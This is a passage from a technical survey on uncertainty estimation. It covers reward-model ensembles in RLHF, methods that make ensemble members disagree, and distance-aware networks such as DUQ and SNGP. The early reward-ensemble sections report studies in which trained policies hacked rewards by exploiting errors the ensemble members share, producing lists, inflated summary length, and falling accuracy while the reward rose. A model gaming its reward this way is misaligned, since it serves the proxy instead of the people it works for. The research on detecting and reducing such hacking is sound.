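Averaging the scores of five ensemble members greatly reduces an error that only one member makes, but not an error that all five share. Shared errors are rare, but a strong enough search will usually find one. Measuring disagreement between the members won't reveal it, because all five give the same score.

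### The first two studies of reward ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported the most encouraging early results. The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges to label pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models on these labels. In some experiments, they first reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five members built on the same pretrained network. The members differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data.

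The researchers compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used each to select the best of up to 12,500 answers. Real quality, as scored by the large model, never declined under the last two, more cautious rules, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final quality by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

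All three rules are related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from the formula

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr] ,$$

where the average is over possible rewards for one answer. A very large β gives the mean, a β close to zero gives the lowest score, and keeping the first two terms of an expansion gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If four members give an answer 3 points and the fifth gives it −2, the mean is 2, the lowest score is −2 and the formula with β = 1 gives −0.42. If all five give it 3 points, the result is 3 for every β. A more cautious rule therefore offers no protection from a unanimous mistake.

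Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) study such mistakes in *Helping or Herding?*. They suspected that reward models built on one pretrained network would be too similar, so they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. On ordinary test data, all 25 were about equally accurate.

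Their choices differed much more. Two reward models with different pretraining chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Reward models that shared their pretraining also overrated the answers that the others scored highest. This fits the earlier finding that networks that start from the same pretrained state end up computing similar functions.

Ensembles with different pretraining did better as a result. The largest reward models selected summaries of online posts, and a still larger reward model compared these with the original model's summaries. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose them, 87.3% when the ensemble's members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90.0% when they differed in pretraining. With reinforcement learning, the more varied ensembles also had the fewest cases of declining quality.

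But the ensembles did not prevent reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against an ensemble whose members had been pretrained differently, and against each member separately, then compared the policies' answers.

- An assistant trained to be helpful began to write about half its answers as lists. This happened with the ensemble and with three of its members. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists.
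- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the original post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing like as long.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, with every member.

The researchers argue that optimisation moves the answers into regions where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way. The summaries fit this explanation well. Length was a simple feature slightly connected to quality, and the reward models seem to have continued that trend far beyond the lengths in the training data. This combines the shared simple features in Shah and colleagues' experiments with the shared extrapolation in the regression examples. The lists are harder to explain, because the preference data did not favour them.

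During reinforcement learning on the summaries, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers became less similar, especially when their pretraining differed, so general agreement among the models was not the cause. They still rewarded the same few features, and an average measure of disagreement would have made the ensemble appear to be working.

The two studies may differ in optimism partly because they measured quality differently. An evaluator misses any errors it shares with the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues first used an evaluator that had learned from the same preference data as the ensemble. When they replaced it with a language model that had not, they found more reward hacking.

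### Newer results

Recent theory is consistent with the more cautious of the two studies. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its average reward approaches the policy for the average of all possible members. The difference in real quality between the two policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members. The policy approaches the best one for the true reward if the members' errors cancel on average. If the members share a bias, adding more only brings the policy closer to the best one for the biased reward. The proof assumes ideal training, and they did not test the result on real ensembles.

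Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the same limit in terms of variance. Let each member's error be a shared part c plus an independent individual part u, with u equally variable for all J members. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u) .$$

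Disagreement among ensemble members depends only on the individual part of their errors. With five members, if the shared and individual parts each have a variance of 1, the average error has a variance of 1.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. If the variance of the shared part rises to 4, the variance of the average error rises to 4.2, but the disagreement stays at 0.8.

They also prove a limit on how far a search can be misled. If the average error is Gaussian with variance v, the best-scoring of K answers is overrated by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant offset. For v = 1.2 and 32 answers, this is 2.88 points. Infinitely many members would reduce v to 1 and the limit to 2.63. Searching 1,024 answers with the original five members would raise the limit to 4.08.

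Even models from different developers can share enough errors for a policy to learn to exploit them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The reward was the average probability, on a log scale, that four models gave to "Yes" when evaluating a solution. The four were fixed Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models and the Qwen model being trained. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

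Afrin and Shihab tested less intense optimisation. They used every combination of five reward models to choose among 32 solutions that a very small language model wrote for each of 120 mathematics problems. The average of all five chose a correct solution for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the typical single reward model. It also overrated its chosen solutions less. None of the more sophisticated ways to combine the scores was reliably better than the plain average at finding correct solutions. A perfect selector would have succeeded on 37% of the problems, so the ensemble's improvement was small compared with the remaining gap.

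In a separate test, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. This correlation may be overstated because the researchers measured errors against the scores of another reward model. Any noise in those scores affects all four measured errors equally, so it looks like a shared error. The ensemble's scores alone cannot distinguish this noise from errors the models actually share. Comparing against two references removes the effect, but only if the references' own errors are independent.

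## Training members to disagree away from the data

The loss for an ordinary ensemble does not reward disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, so any disagreement there is a by-product of random initialisation. Several methods try to produce disagreement deliberately. Some give each member a random component that training cannot remove, or push the members to differ from one another. Others enlarge the weights that barely affect the training loss, or penalise agreement on a set of unlabelled inputs.

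### Randomness that training cannot erase

In a linear model, weight decay gradually removes the disagreement left over from random starting weights, because it pulls every member towards zero. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, proposed pulling each member towards a different point instead. In their anchored ensembles, member m draws a random list of weights aₘ, its anchor, before training. It then minimises

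$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i;w_m)\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert w_m-a_m\rVert^2 ,$$

where λ sets the strength of the pull. Classifiers use cross-entropy in place of the squared error.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a random function to each member's output. Each member predicts f(x; θₘ) + βpₘ(x), where pₘ is a second network with fixed random weights and β sets its scale. Training adjusts only θₘ, so that the sum fits the data. Where there are no data, training does not directly force the trained network to cancel the fixed one.

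In a linear model the two methods are the same. Let the trained part be θₘ·x and the frozen part aₘ·x, so that the member's total weights are wₘ = θₘ + aₘ. Ordinary weight decay on θₘ then penalises ‖wₘ − aₘ‖², exactly as anchoring does. In directions perpendicular to every training input, the data exert no force, so the penalty alone decides and the weights settle at the anchor. If the anchors have standard deviation τ and λ is small, the ensemble variance is

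$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]\approx\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2 ,$$

where ‖Px‖ is again the distance from x to the span of the training inputs. In the earlier two-coordinate example, anchors with a standard deviation of 0.1 give a spread of 10 at (1, 100), however long training lasts. Weight decay towards zero had cut it to 0.07.

The variance is less accurate in directions that the data partly determine. For a single weight, the trained value is an average of the least-squares estimate and the anchor, and the anchor's share is λ/(S + λ), where S is the sum of the squared training inputs. The variance across members is therefore τ²(λ/(S + λ))². The exact Bayesian variance, when λ is the noise variance divided by τ², is τ²λ/(S + λ). At S = λ the variance across members is τ²/4 and the exact variance is τ²/2, while at S = 0 both equal τ². Pearce and colleagues proved that under Gaussian assumptions anchoring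 generally understates the variance, but is exact for parameters that the data do not constrain. Osband and colleagues showed that adding random noise to each member's training targets makes the variance exact in the linear case.

ReLU networks contain parameters that the training data do not constrain. For example, if the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, the unit max(0, x − 1.5) outputs zero for all of them, so its outgoing weight has no effect on the loss. Weight decay shrinks that weight to zero in every member, while anchoring keeps it near a random value that differs between members. If those values have a standard deviation of 1, the unit would contribute a standard deviation of 3.5 to the ensemble's predictions at x = 5, where it outputs 3.5.

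A frozen function does not guarantee that members disagree everywhere. If the trained and frozen parts are both ReLU networks without bias terms, members that agree at a training input also agree at every scaled-up copy of it.

For classifiers, more variation in the slopes makes a unanimous vote less likely. In the earlier vote calculation, five independent members were unanimous 89% of the time when the shared tendency was twice the standard deviation of the slopes. Doubling that standard deviation reduces this to 42%, and quadrupling it reduces it to 16%.

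Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of clothing and counted predictions with at least 90% confidence.

| Test images | Five members, no penalty | Five members, weight decay | Five members, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 73.3% | 63.4% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR photographs | 30.1% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| Digits | 10.4% | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Distorted images | 36.4% | 34.2% | 24.6% |
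| Noise | 4.5% | 14.3% | 0.6% |

Anchored members made fewer confident predictions than members with weight decay on all four kinds of unfamiliar image, and almost as many on the training data. On a further set of "edge" images, which were the hardest for the networks to distinguish from familiar ones, anchoring did slightly worse than weight decay, with confident predictions on 45.2% of the images compared with 42.9%.

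Osband and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps an agent explore. Their agent picks one ensemble member at random for each attempt at a task and acts on that member's estimates of future reward. In one task, a single sequence of N moves earns a reward and every other sequence earns nothing or less. Ensembles with frozen functions learned this task in time that grew roughly as N³. Ensembles without them could not solve the larger versions, and neither could ensembles anchored to their starting weights. The researchers suggest that in a large network, a pull on the weights does little to control the output. An agent does well on these tasks if disagreement leads it to new states, so the results do not show whether the amount of disagreement is right.

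### Repulsion between members

Anchors and frozen functions are drawn independently, so two members can still end up close together. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, added a force between members. At each step, member i moves by

$$\varepsilon\left[\nabla\log p(w_i\mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}\right],$$

where ε is the step size, D the training data and both gradients are with respect to wᵢ. The first term is ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. In the second, k is a kernel that is large when two members have similar weights, and subtracting its gradient moves wᵢ away from its neighbours. With infinitely many members, the ensemble converges to the Bayesian posterior for the chosen prior.

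Networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried a kernel that compares the members' outputs. Comparing two functions at every input is impossible, so they compared them on batches of training data, where the loss already pushes the members to agree. Any extra disagreement elsewhere has to come indirectly, from how each network generalises.

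The table gives AUROC for two simple versions of the method.

| Trained on, tested on | Score | Ordinary ensemble | Weights repel | Outputs repel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, digits | Total entropy | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| Clothing, digits | Disagreement | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Total entropy | 0.843 | 0.838 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Disagreement | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.758 |

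Repulsion between the members' outputs made disagreement a better detector on both tasks. On CIFAR-10 it also made total entropy a worse detector, and the ordinary ensemble's entropy remained the best detector. Repulsion between weights changed little. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) describes other versions that apply repulsion to the members' internal features or to the gradients of their outputs with respect to the input.

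### Weights as large as the data allow

de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, reversed weight decay. Their method, DARE, trains each member separately on

$$\mathcal{L}(w)-\lambda\,\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\log w_k^2 ,$$

where 𝓛 is the training loss and d the number of weights. After every batch, λ is 1 if the loss is below a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise. The weights therefore grow until the fit becomes too poor, then training repairs the fit, and the cycle repeats. In the experiments on traffic cameras below, the threshold was 25% above an ordinary ensemble's validation loss.

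For a linear model, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of weight k across members is

$$\sigma_k^2=\max\!\left(\frac{B}{s_k^2}-w_k^{*2},\;0\right),$$

where s²ₖ is the mean square of feature k in the training data, w*ₖ is the correct weight and B grows with the threshold. Suppose two features have mean squares of 1 and 0.0001, the correct weights are 2 and 0, and B is 0.01. The first weight does not vary at all, while the second has a standard deviation of 10. An input with a typical value of 0.01 for the second feature gets a spread of only 0.1. If that value is 1, a hundred times larger, the spread is 10. DARE thus responds most to features that were nearly silent during training.

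The researchers tested the method on networks that count vehicles in traffic-camera images. On cameras absent from the training data, the negative log-likelihood fell from 6.04 for an ordinary ensemble to 3.64, but on familiar cameras it rose from 1.03 to 1.18. The method also lowered it from 3.66 to 2.99 on images partly hidden by a large bus, but not on images blurred by rain.

Classification was harder because, with a softmax, larger weights produce more confident predictions. De Mathelin and colleagues replaced the softmax and cross-entropy with plain outputs and squared error. Much of the improvement came from that change. For networks trained on clothing and tested on digits, AUROC was 0.627 for an ordinary ensemble, 0.930 for one with squared error alone and 0.974 with DARE. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, it was 0.864 with ordinary training and only 0.827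 with DARE.

MaxWEnt, a later method by the same team, learns a distribution over weights centred on a trained network. Its objective makes this distribution as wide as possible while keeping the average training loss low (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*). The SVD version varies combinations of weights instead of individual ones.

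They compared it with earlier methods, including one that rewards disagreement on random inputs. The first two columns show AUROC averaged over eight small regression data sets, with the unfamiliar inputs either outside the training range or in a gap within it.

| Method | Outside the range | In the gap | New traffic cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.759 | 0.676 | 0.521 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.758 | 0.689 | 0.510 |
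| Repulsive ensemble | 0.776 | 0.693 | 0.546 |
| Disagreement on random inputs | 0.756 | 0.645 | 0.572 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD, one network | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.923 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD, five networks | 0.927 | 0.873 | 0.969 |

Anchoring and repulsion were hardly better than ordinary training here. Anchoring may have helped so little partly because the researchers chose its settings by the loss on familiar data. As they point out, that criterion ignores uncertainty elsewhere and can favour settings with little diversity.

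### Disagreement on chosen inputs

Even with larger weights, ensemble members may all rely on the same simple feature. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) address this problem directly with a method called D-BAT, which needs labelled training data and a separate set of unlabelled, unfamiliar inputs.

The first member trains as usual. The second minimises its training loss plus α times a penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled inputs. With two classes, the penalty at an unlabelled input is

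$$A=-\ln\bigl[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\bigr],$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two members' probabilities for the first class. The bracket is the probability that they give different answers if each draws one from its own probabilities. If p₁ is 0.99, the penalty is 3.92 when p₂ is also 0.99, 0.69 when p₂ is 0.5 and 0.02 when p₂ is 0.01. Further members train in turn against all earlier ones. Training two members at once proved unstable.

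The researchers tested D-BAT on images in which two features predict the training label equally well, including images of digits stacked above cars or trucks, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments. In the test images, only the harder feature predicts the label. The table shows the accuracy of a single ordinary network and of the better of two D-BAT members.

| Easy and hard feature | Ordinary network | D-BAT, unlabelled inputs like the test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled inputs |
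|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

With colour as the easy feature and digit shape as the hard one, accuracy rose from 12.3% to 90.2%, which shows that one member learned the harder feature. The average of the two members may still be inaccurate, because they are supposed to contradict each other on such images. Finding out which member is right still requires labels.

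The last column shows how much the result depends on the unlabelled set. In the vehicle experiment, this set contained digits stacked above frogs, cats and other objects, but no cars or trucks. A second member can then satisfy both parts of its objective without learning to tell cars from trucks, by following the digit when the image contains a vehicle and reversing its answer otherwise. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when recognising the unlabelled inputs is easier than learning another feature. This probably explains part of the drop to 58%. Their proof that the second member learns the other feature requires unlabelled inputs in which the two features indicate different labels.

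DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn proposed in 2022, also trains on unlabelled inputs. As Pagliardini and colleagues describe it, DivDis minimises the mutual information between two members' predictions, meaning how well one member's answers predict the other's across those inputs. Two members that always contradict each other have high mutual information, because each answer can be predicted from the other. DivDis therefore favours unrelated answers, whereas D-BAT favours opposite ones. If digits and vehicles are paired at random, a member that classifies by digit and one that classifies by vehicle agree on half the images. D-BAT penalises that agreement even though it is correct, so α must be small enough that the labels outweigh the penalty.

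D-BAT also reduced overconfidence in a favourable case, where the unlabelled images had the same size and style as the test images. D-BAT ensembles trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five as unlabelled data, mostly gave the CIFAR-100 test images probabilities below 0.7, while ordinary ensembles often exceeded 0.9. Inputs drawn at random seem to be a poor substitute for such unlabelled images, judging by the results for that method in the MaxWEnt comparison.

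OrthoP, a method from Morwani and colleagues, needs no unlabelled data. It finds the input directions that the first member uses, removes them from the training data and trains the next member on what remains. The resulting ensembles were more robust to random noise. But the method works only for features that correspond to directions in the input, and the remaining directions must still predict the label.

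### The cost in accuracy

Two members with accuracy a can give different answers on at most 2(1 − a) of the inputs, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they differ. The limit is 10% for members that are 95% accurate and 2% for members that are 99% accurate. On familiar data, a method can push disagreement past this limit only by making members less accurate. Abe and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, argue on similar grounds that forcing members to disagree can harm ensembles of large, accurate networks.

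The experiments in this section used fairly small networks, and their losses were modest. The negative correlation method in the table penalises members for correlated errors on the training data.

| Method | Data | Ordinary ensemble | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative correlation | Clothing | 89.2% | 86.1% |
| DARE | Clothing | 89.2% | 87.2% |
| Anchoring | Clothing | 89.0% | 88.0% |
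| Outputs repel | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 84.9% |
| D-BAT | Five CIFAR-10 classes | 92.0% | 91.2% |

The largest loss came from the method that enforces diversity on the training data, as one would expect from the arithmetic. D-BAT penalises agreement only on the unlabelled inputs, where the need for accuracy on familiar data does not limit how much members can disagree. If the unlabelled set includes familiar inputs by mistake, the limit applies to those inputs.

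For MaxWEnt, de Mathelin and colleagues instead use the full distribution of weights to detect unfamiliar inputs and a narrower version of it to make predictions. They do this because, on familiar data, the full distribution in the SVD version with five networks gave intervals more than 50 times as wide as an ordinary ensemble's, too wide to be useful. The narrower distribution reduced them to about the ordinary ensemble's width. Using both distributions requires a second round of computation for each input.

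A related objection is that diversity may not help detection at all. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble*, attribute this view to Abe and colleagues' earlier comparison of ensembles with single larger networks. They reply that random starts produce too little diversity to help. They measured diversity by fitting a linear map from one network's features to another's and checking how well the features of each image matched. On a scale from 0 to 1, two networks trained with cross-entropy scored 0.86. A network trained with cross-entropy and one trained without labels, to recognise altered copies of the same image, scored 0.09. Ensembles that mixed such training tasks detected unfamiliar images better than ordinary ensembles. This is evidence that different features are useful, but it does not answer the objection to forced disagreement,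 because each network trains on its own task and is not pushed to disagree with the others.

### Ignorance or the chosen prior

In the linear model, the data determine where anchored members can disagree, but the designer sets the size of the disagreement by choosing the anchors' standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives a spread of 10 at (1, 100), and a standard deviation of 1 gives a spread of 100. If the correct answer there is 52 and the ensemble's mean is 2, the error is 50, which is five times the first spread and half the second. Both ensembles fit the training data equally well. DARE's threshold and D-BAT's unlabelled set play a similar role, though the unlabelled set also influences where members disagree.

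De Mathelin and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that if some network in the chosen class fits the training data but gives an enormous output elsewhere, nobody can rule it out without further assumptions, so the uncertainty there should be enormous. Limiting the weights at test time adds an assumption of smoothness and narrows the intervals. On this view, the size of the disagreement depends on what the designer is willing to assume, though ranking inputs by disagreement can still be informative.

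The traffic-camera data offer some support for the extra disagreement, which can be checked only against prediction errors. The ordinary ensemble's negative log-likelihood was about six times as high on new cameras as on familiar ones, so its confidence on the new cameras was clearly misplaced. Without that evidence, flagging every image from a new camera could seem like a false alarm, since people might expect a vehicle counter to work there. In images from another day, raindrops gradually covered the lens until even human annotators could not count the vehicles. MaxWEnt's intervals widened as the view got worse, while the ordinary ensemble's did not.

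None of these methods can restore information that a shared feature extractor has discarded. This limit applies to the traffic-camera networks and DARE's CIFAR-10 networks, which all used features from a single pretrained network. Anchors or frozen functions would also not help in Young's simulated tasks, where training teaches every member to predict 50%.

Some of these methods are still used. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a study of classifiers that separate real astronomical events from false detections, describes repulsion between outputs as one of its methods. But these methods have not replaced ordinary deep ensembles, which researchers used in the recent studies of road networks and car bodies.

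## Networks that measure distance from the training data

Methods that force ensemble members to disagree require the designer to choose how much they disagree far from the data. Another approach trains a single network whose uncertainty rises with an input's distance from the training data, as the uncertainty of a Gaussian process (GP) does. A single network also needs about a fifth of the computation of a five-member ensemble.

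### What distance awareness requires

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, call a model distance-aware if some measure u of its uncertainty, such as entropy or variance, satisfies

$$u(x)=v\bigl(d(x)\bigr) ,$$

where d(x) is the average squared distance between x and the training inputs, and v is a monotonic function. Taken literally, this definition gives odd results for data in clusters. Suppose half the training inputs lie at −10 and half at 10. The average squared distance is 100 for the empty point at 0 and 200 for a training input at 10, so the empty point counts as closer to the data. A GP with a length scale of 1, which the paper gives as an example of a distance-aware model, is most uncertain in the empty middle. It's better to read the definition loosely, as distance from the nearest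 training data.

The argument for this property considers the worst case. Suppose that far from the data the true class could be any of ten, and that a prediction's loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the true class. Equal probabilities then cost 2.30 nats whatever the true class is. A prediction that gives 0.99 to one class and splits the rest equally could cost 6.80. Liu and colleagues proved that equal probabilities are the best choice in this sense for a broad family of losses. The best prediction overall is a mixture,

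$$p(y\mid x)=\pi(x)\,p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)+\frac{1-\pi(x)}{C} ,$$

where π(x) is the probability that x comes from the same domain as the training data, p_train is what the model learned there and C is the number of classes. If the model has learned to give a class 0.95 and π(x) is 0.4, the mixture gives it 0.44.

The researchers conclude that a model must measure an input's distance from the training data to estimate π(x). This conclusion is less rigorous than the proof, since a model could also estimate π(x) from examples of unfamiliar inputs, as PreLoad does. The worst case can also be too pessimistic. In a longer version of the paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) give the example of a pickup truck shown to a network trained only on trucks, which can sensibly favor "truck".

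A distance-aware network needs a feature extractor that keeps different inputs apart and an output layer that measures distance between feature vectors. The earlier example of a handwritten zero stacked above a truck shows why it needs both. Let one feature be 1 for a zero and −1 for a one, and another be 1 for a car and −1 for a truck. The training images then lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the new image lies at (1, −1). Given one noise-free training example of each kind, a GP with a length scale of 1 has 96% of its prior variance at the new image, and its mean is undecided between the classes. If the extractor drops the vehicle feature, the new image looks the same as a zero with a car, and the variance is zero. Even if the extractor kept that feature, an ordinary output layer would not use it to measure distance from the training data, because the layer's confidence depends on distance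 from the decision boundary.

### Keeping inputs apart

An extractor h is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for every pair of inputs,

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\;\le\;L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The lower bound rules out feature collapse. The upper bound stops small changes, such as pixel noise, from moving the features far. However, a positive L₁ can still be too small to help. The earlier extractor that multiplies x₂ by 0.001 satisfies both bounds, with L₁ = 0.001 and L₂ = 1.

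If L₁ is positive, the features eventually move arbitrarily far from those of the training data as the input moves outward along a ray. An exact GP with a bell-shaped kernel and a prior mean of zero then returns to its prior, and the class probabilities become equal. In principle, this solves the problem of ReLU classifiers becoming certain far from their data. For unfamiliar images of ordinary size, the result depends on how large L₁ is.

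Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a learned change to their input: h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant α below 1, meaning that it never changes by more than α times the change in its input. For two inputs,

$$h(x)-h(x')=(x-x')+\bigl(g(x)-g(x')\bigr) ,$$

and the second bracket is at most α times as long as the first. It can shorten or lengthen the total by at most that much, so

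$$(1-\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

These factors multiply from block to block. After ten blocks they are as follows.

| α | Lower factor, (1 − α)¹⁰ | Upper factor, (1 + α)¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 |

With α = 0.9, two inputs 100 apart could have features only 10⁻⁸ apart, which a GP with a length scale of 1 would treat as the same point. Real networks probably do better, because the worst case requires every block to shrink the same difference as much as it can. But the guarantee is almost worthless at this depth. A smaller α strengthens the guarantee but also keeps each block close to copying its input, which limits what the network can learn.

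In practice, researchers often allow values of α for which there is no guarantee. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit on each layer to 3 in their deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) method, because this was the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Once α can reach 1, the lower bound disappears. For example, g(x) = −x has α = 1, and the layer's output, x + g(x), is then zero for every input.

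The proof also assumes that inputs and features have the same number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while DUE's feature vector has 640. Any continuous map from the larger space to the smaller one must give some different images the same feature vector. Liu and colleagues accept this and aim to preserve distances only approximately, since a useful network has to discard some information. Real photographs also fill only a small part of the space of possible images, so an extractor could give them distinct feature vectors even if other images share one.

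### Gradient penalties, normalised weights and reversible layers

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, encourage sensitivity to the input with a penalty on gradients. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), gives each class c a score K_c(x) and adds

$$\lambda\Bigl[\bigl\lVert\nabla_x\textstyle\sum_c K_c(x)\bigr\rVert^2-1\Bigr]^2$$

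to the training loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1. A one-sided version, which penalises only longer gradients, would also be zero for a network that gives every input the same output. On the half-moons data, DUQ was certain only near the training points with the two-sided penalty, and did much worse with the one-sided penalty or none.

However, a gradient describes the change in only one direction. If the summed score equals x₁, its gradient has length 1 everywhere and the penalty is zero, even though x₂ has no effect. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that collapse still seems mathematically possible and call their explanation of the penalty's success speculative. The penalty also slows training because it requires differentiating a gradient. In the later DUE experiments, DUQ took 3.5 times as long to run as an ordinary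 network. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's penalty with a network that has both Lipschitz bounds built in.

Spectral normalisation is faster. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 107 seconds with DUE, which uses it, and 103 with an ordinary network. A weight matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. At each training step, the method estimates this norm and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a limit c. If the norm is 5 and c is 2, for example, it multiplies the matrix by 0.4. For most convolutions, though, DUE can underestimate the norm, so the true norm can exceed c. The method also limits only stretching. A matrix of zeros would satisfy it, so the lower bound has to come from the residual connections.

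Batch normalisation can undo the limit on how much a layer stretches differences between inputs. It multiplies channel i by γᵢ/√Varᵢ, where γᵢ is a learned scale and Varᵢ is the channel's variance, so a channel that varies little gets a large factor. In trained residual networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found factors of up to about 12, and 95% were above 1. A convolution with a norm of 1, followed by batch normalisation with a factor of 12, can stretch a difference twelvefold. The SNGP method of Liu and colleagues leaves batch normalisation layers unconstrained, while DUE constrains them too.

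Reversible networks use layers whose inputs can be recovered exactly from their outputs, and never reduce the number of dimensions. This can guarantee a bi-Lipschitz extractor, but these networks need much more memory and are harder to train.

### Class centroids

DUQ's output layer compares an input's features with a typical point for each class, called its centroid. The score for class c is

$$K_c(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c h(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right) ,$$

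where e_c is the centroid, W_c a learned matrix, n the number of coordinates and σ the length scale. The centroid is a moving average of the transformed features of the class's training examples. If the mean squared difference per coordinate is σ², the score is 0.61. At 9σ² it is 0.011. Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, but these scores can all be close to zero, and the network can thus reject every class.

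This layer cannot distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* points out that a digit halfway between a 3 and an 8 can lie some distance from both centroids and get low scores, much as an image that isn't a digit would. Training also becomes unstable with many classes. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) could not get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100, which they attribute to noisy centroids.

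### A Gaussian process with finitely many features

SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, uses an approximate GP as its output layer. An exact GP would have to invert a matrix with a row for every training example. SNGP instead computes D random features of the extractor's output,

$$\phi(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\;\cos\bigl(W h(x)+b\bigr) ,$$

where W and b stay at their random starting values. Each logit is a weighted sum of these features, and training learns only the weights in this sum along with the extractor. Averaged over the random choices, φ(x)·φ(x′) equals exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²/2), the bell-shaped kernel. The weighted sum therefore approximates a GP.

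A Laplace approximation gives the variance of the logit. For two classes it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=\phi(x)^{\top}\Bigl(\tau I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}\phi(x) ,$$

where φᵢ and pᵢ are the features and predicted probability for training example i, and τ controls the prior. SNGP then divides the logit by √(1 + π·Var/8), the correction that Kristiadi and colleagues used for their Gaussian weights. Their ReLU features grow along a ray, but cosines stay between −1 and 1, so SNGP's logits cannot grow without limit.

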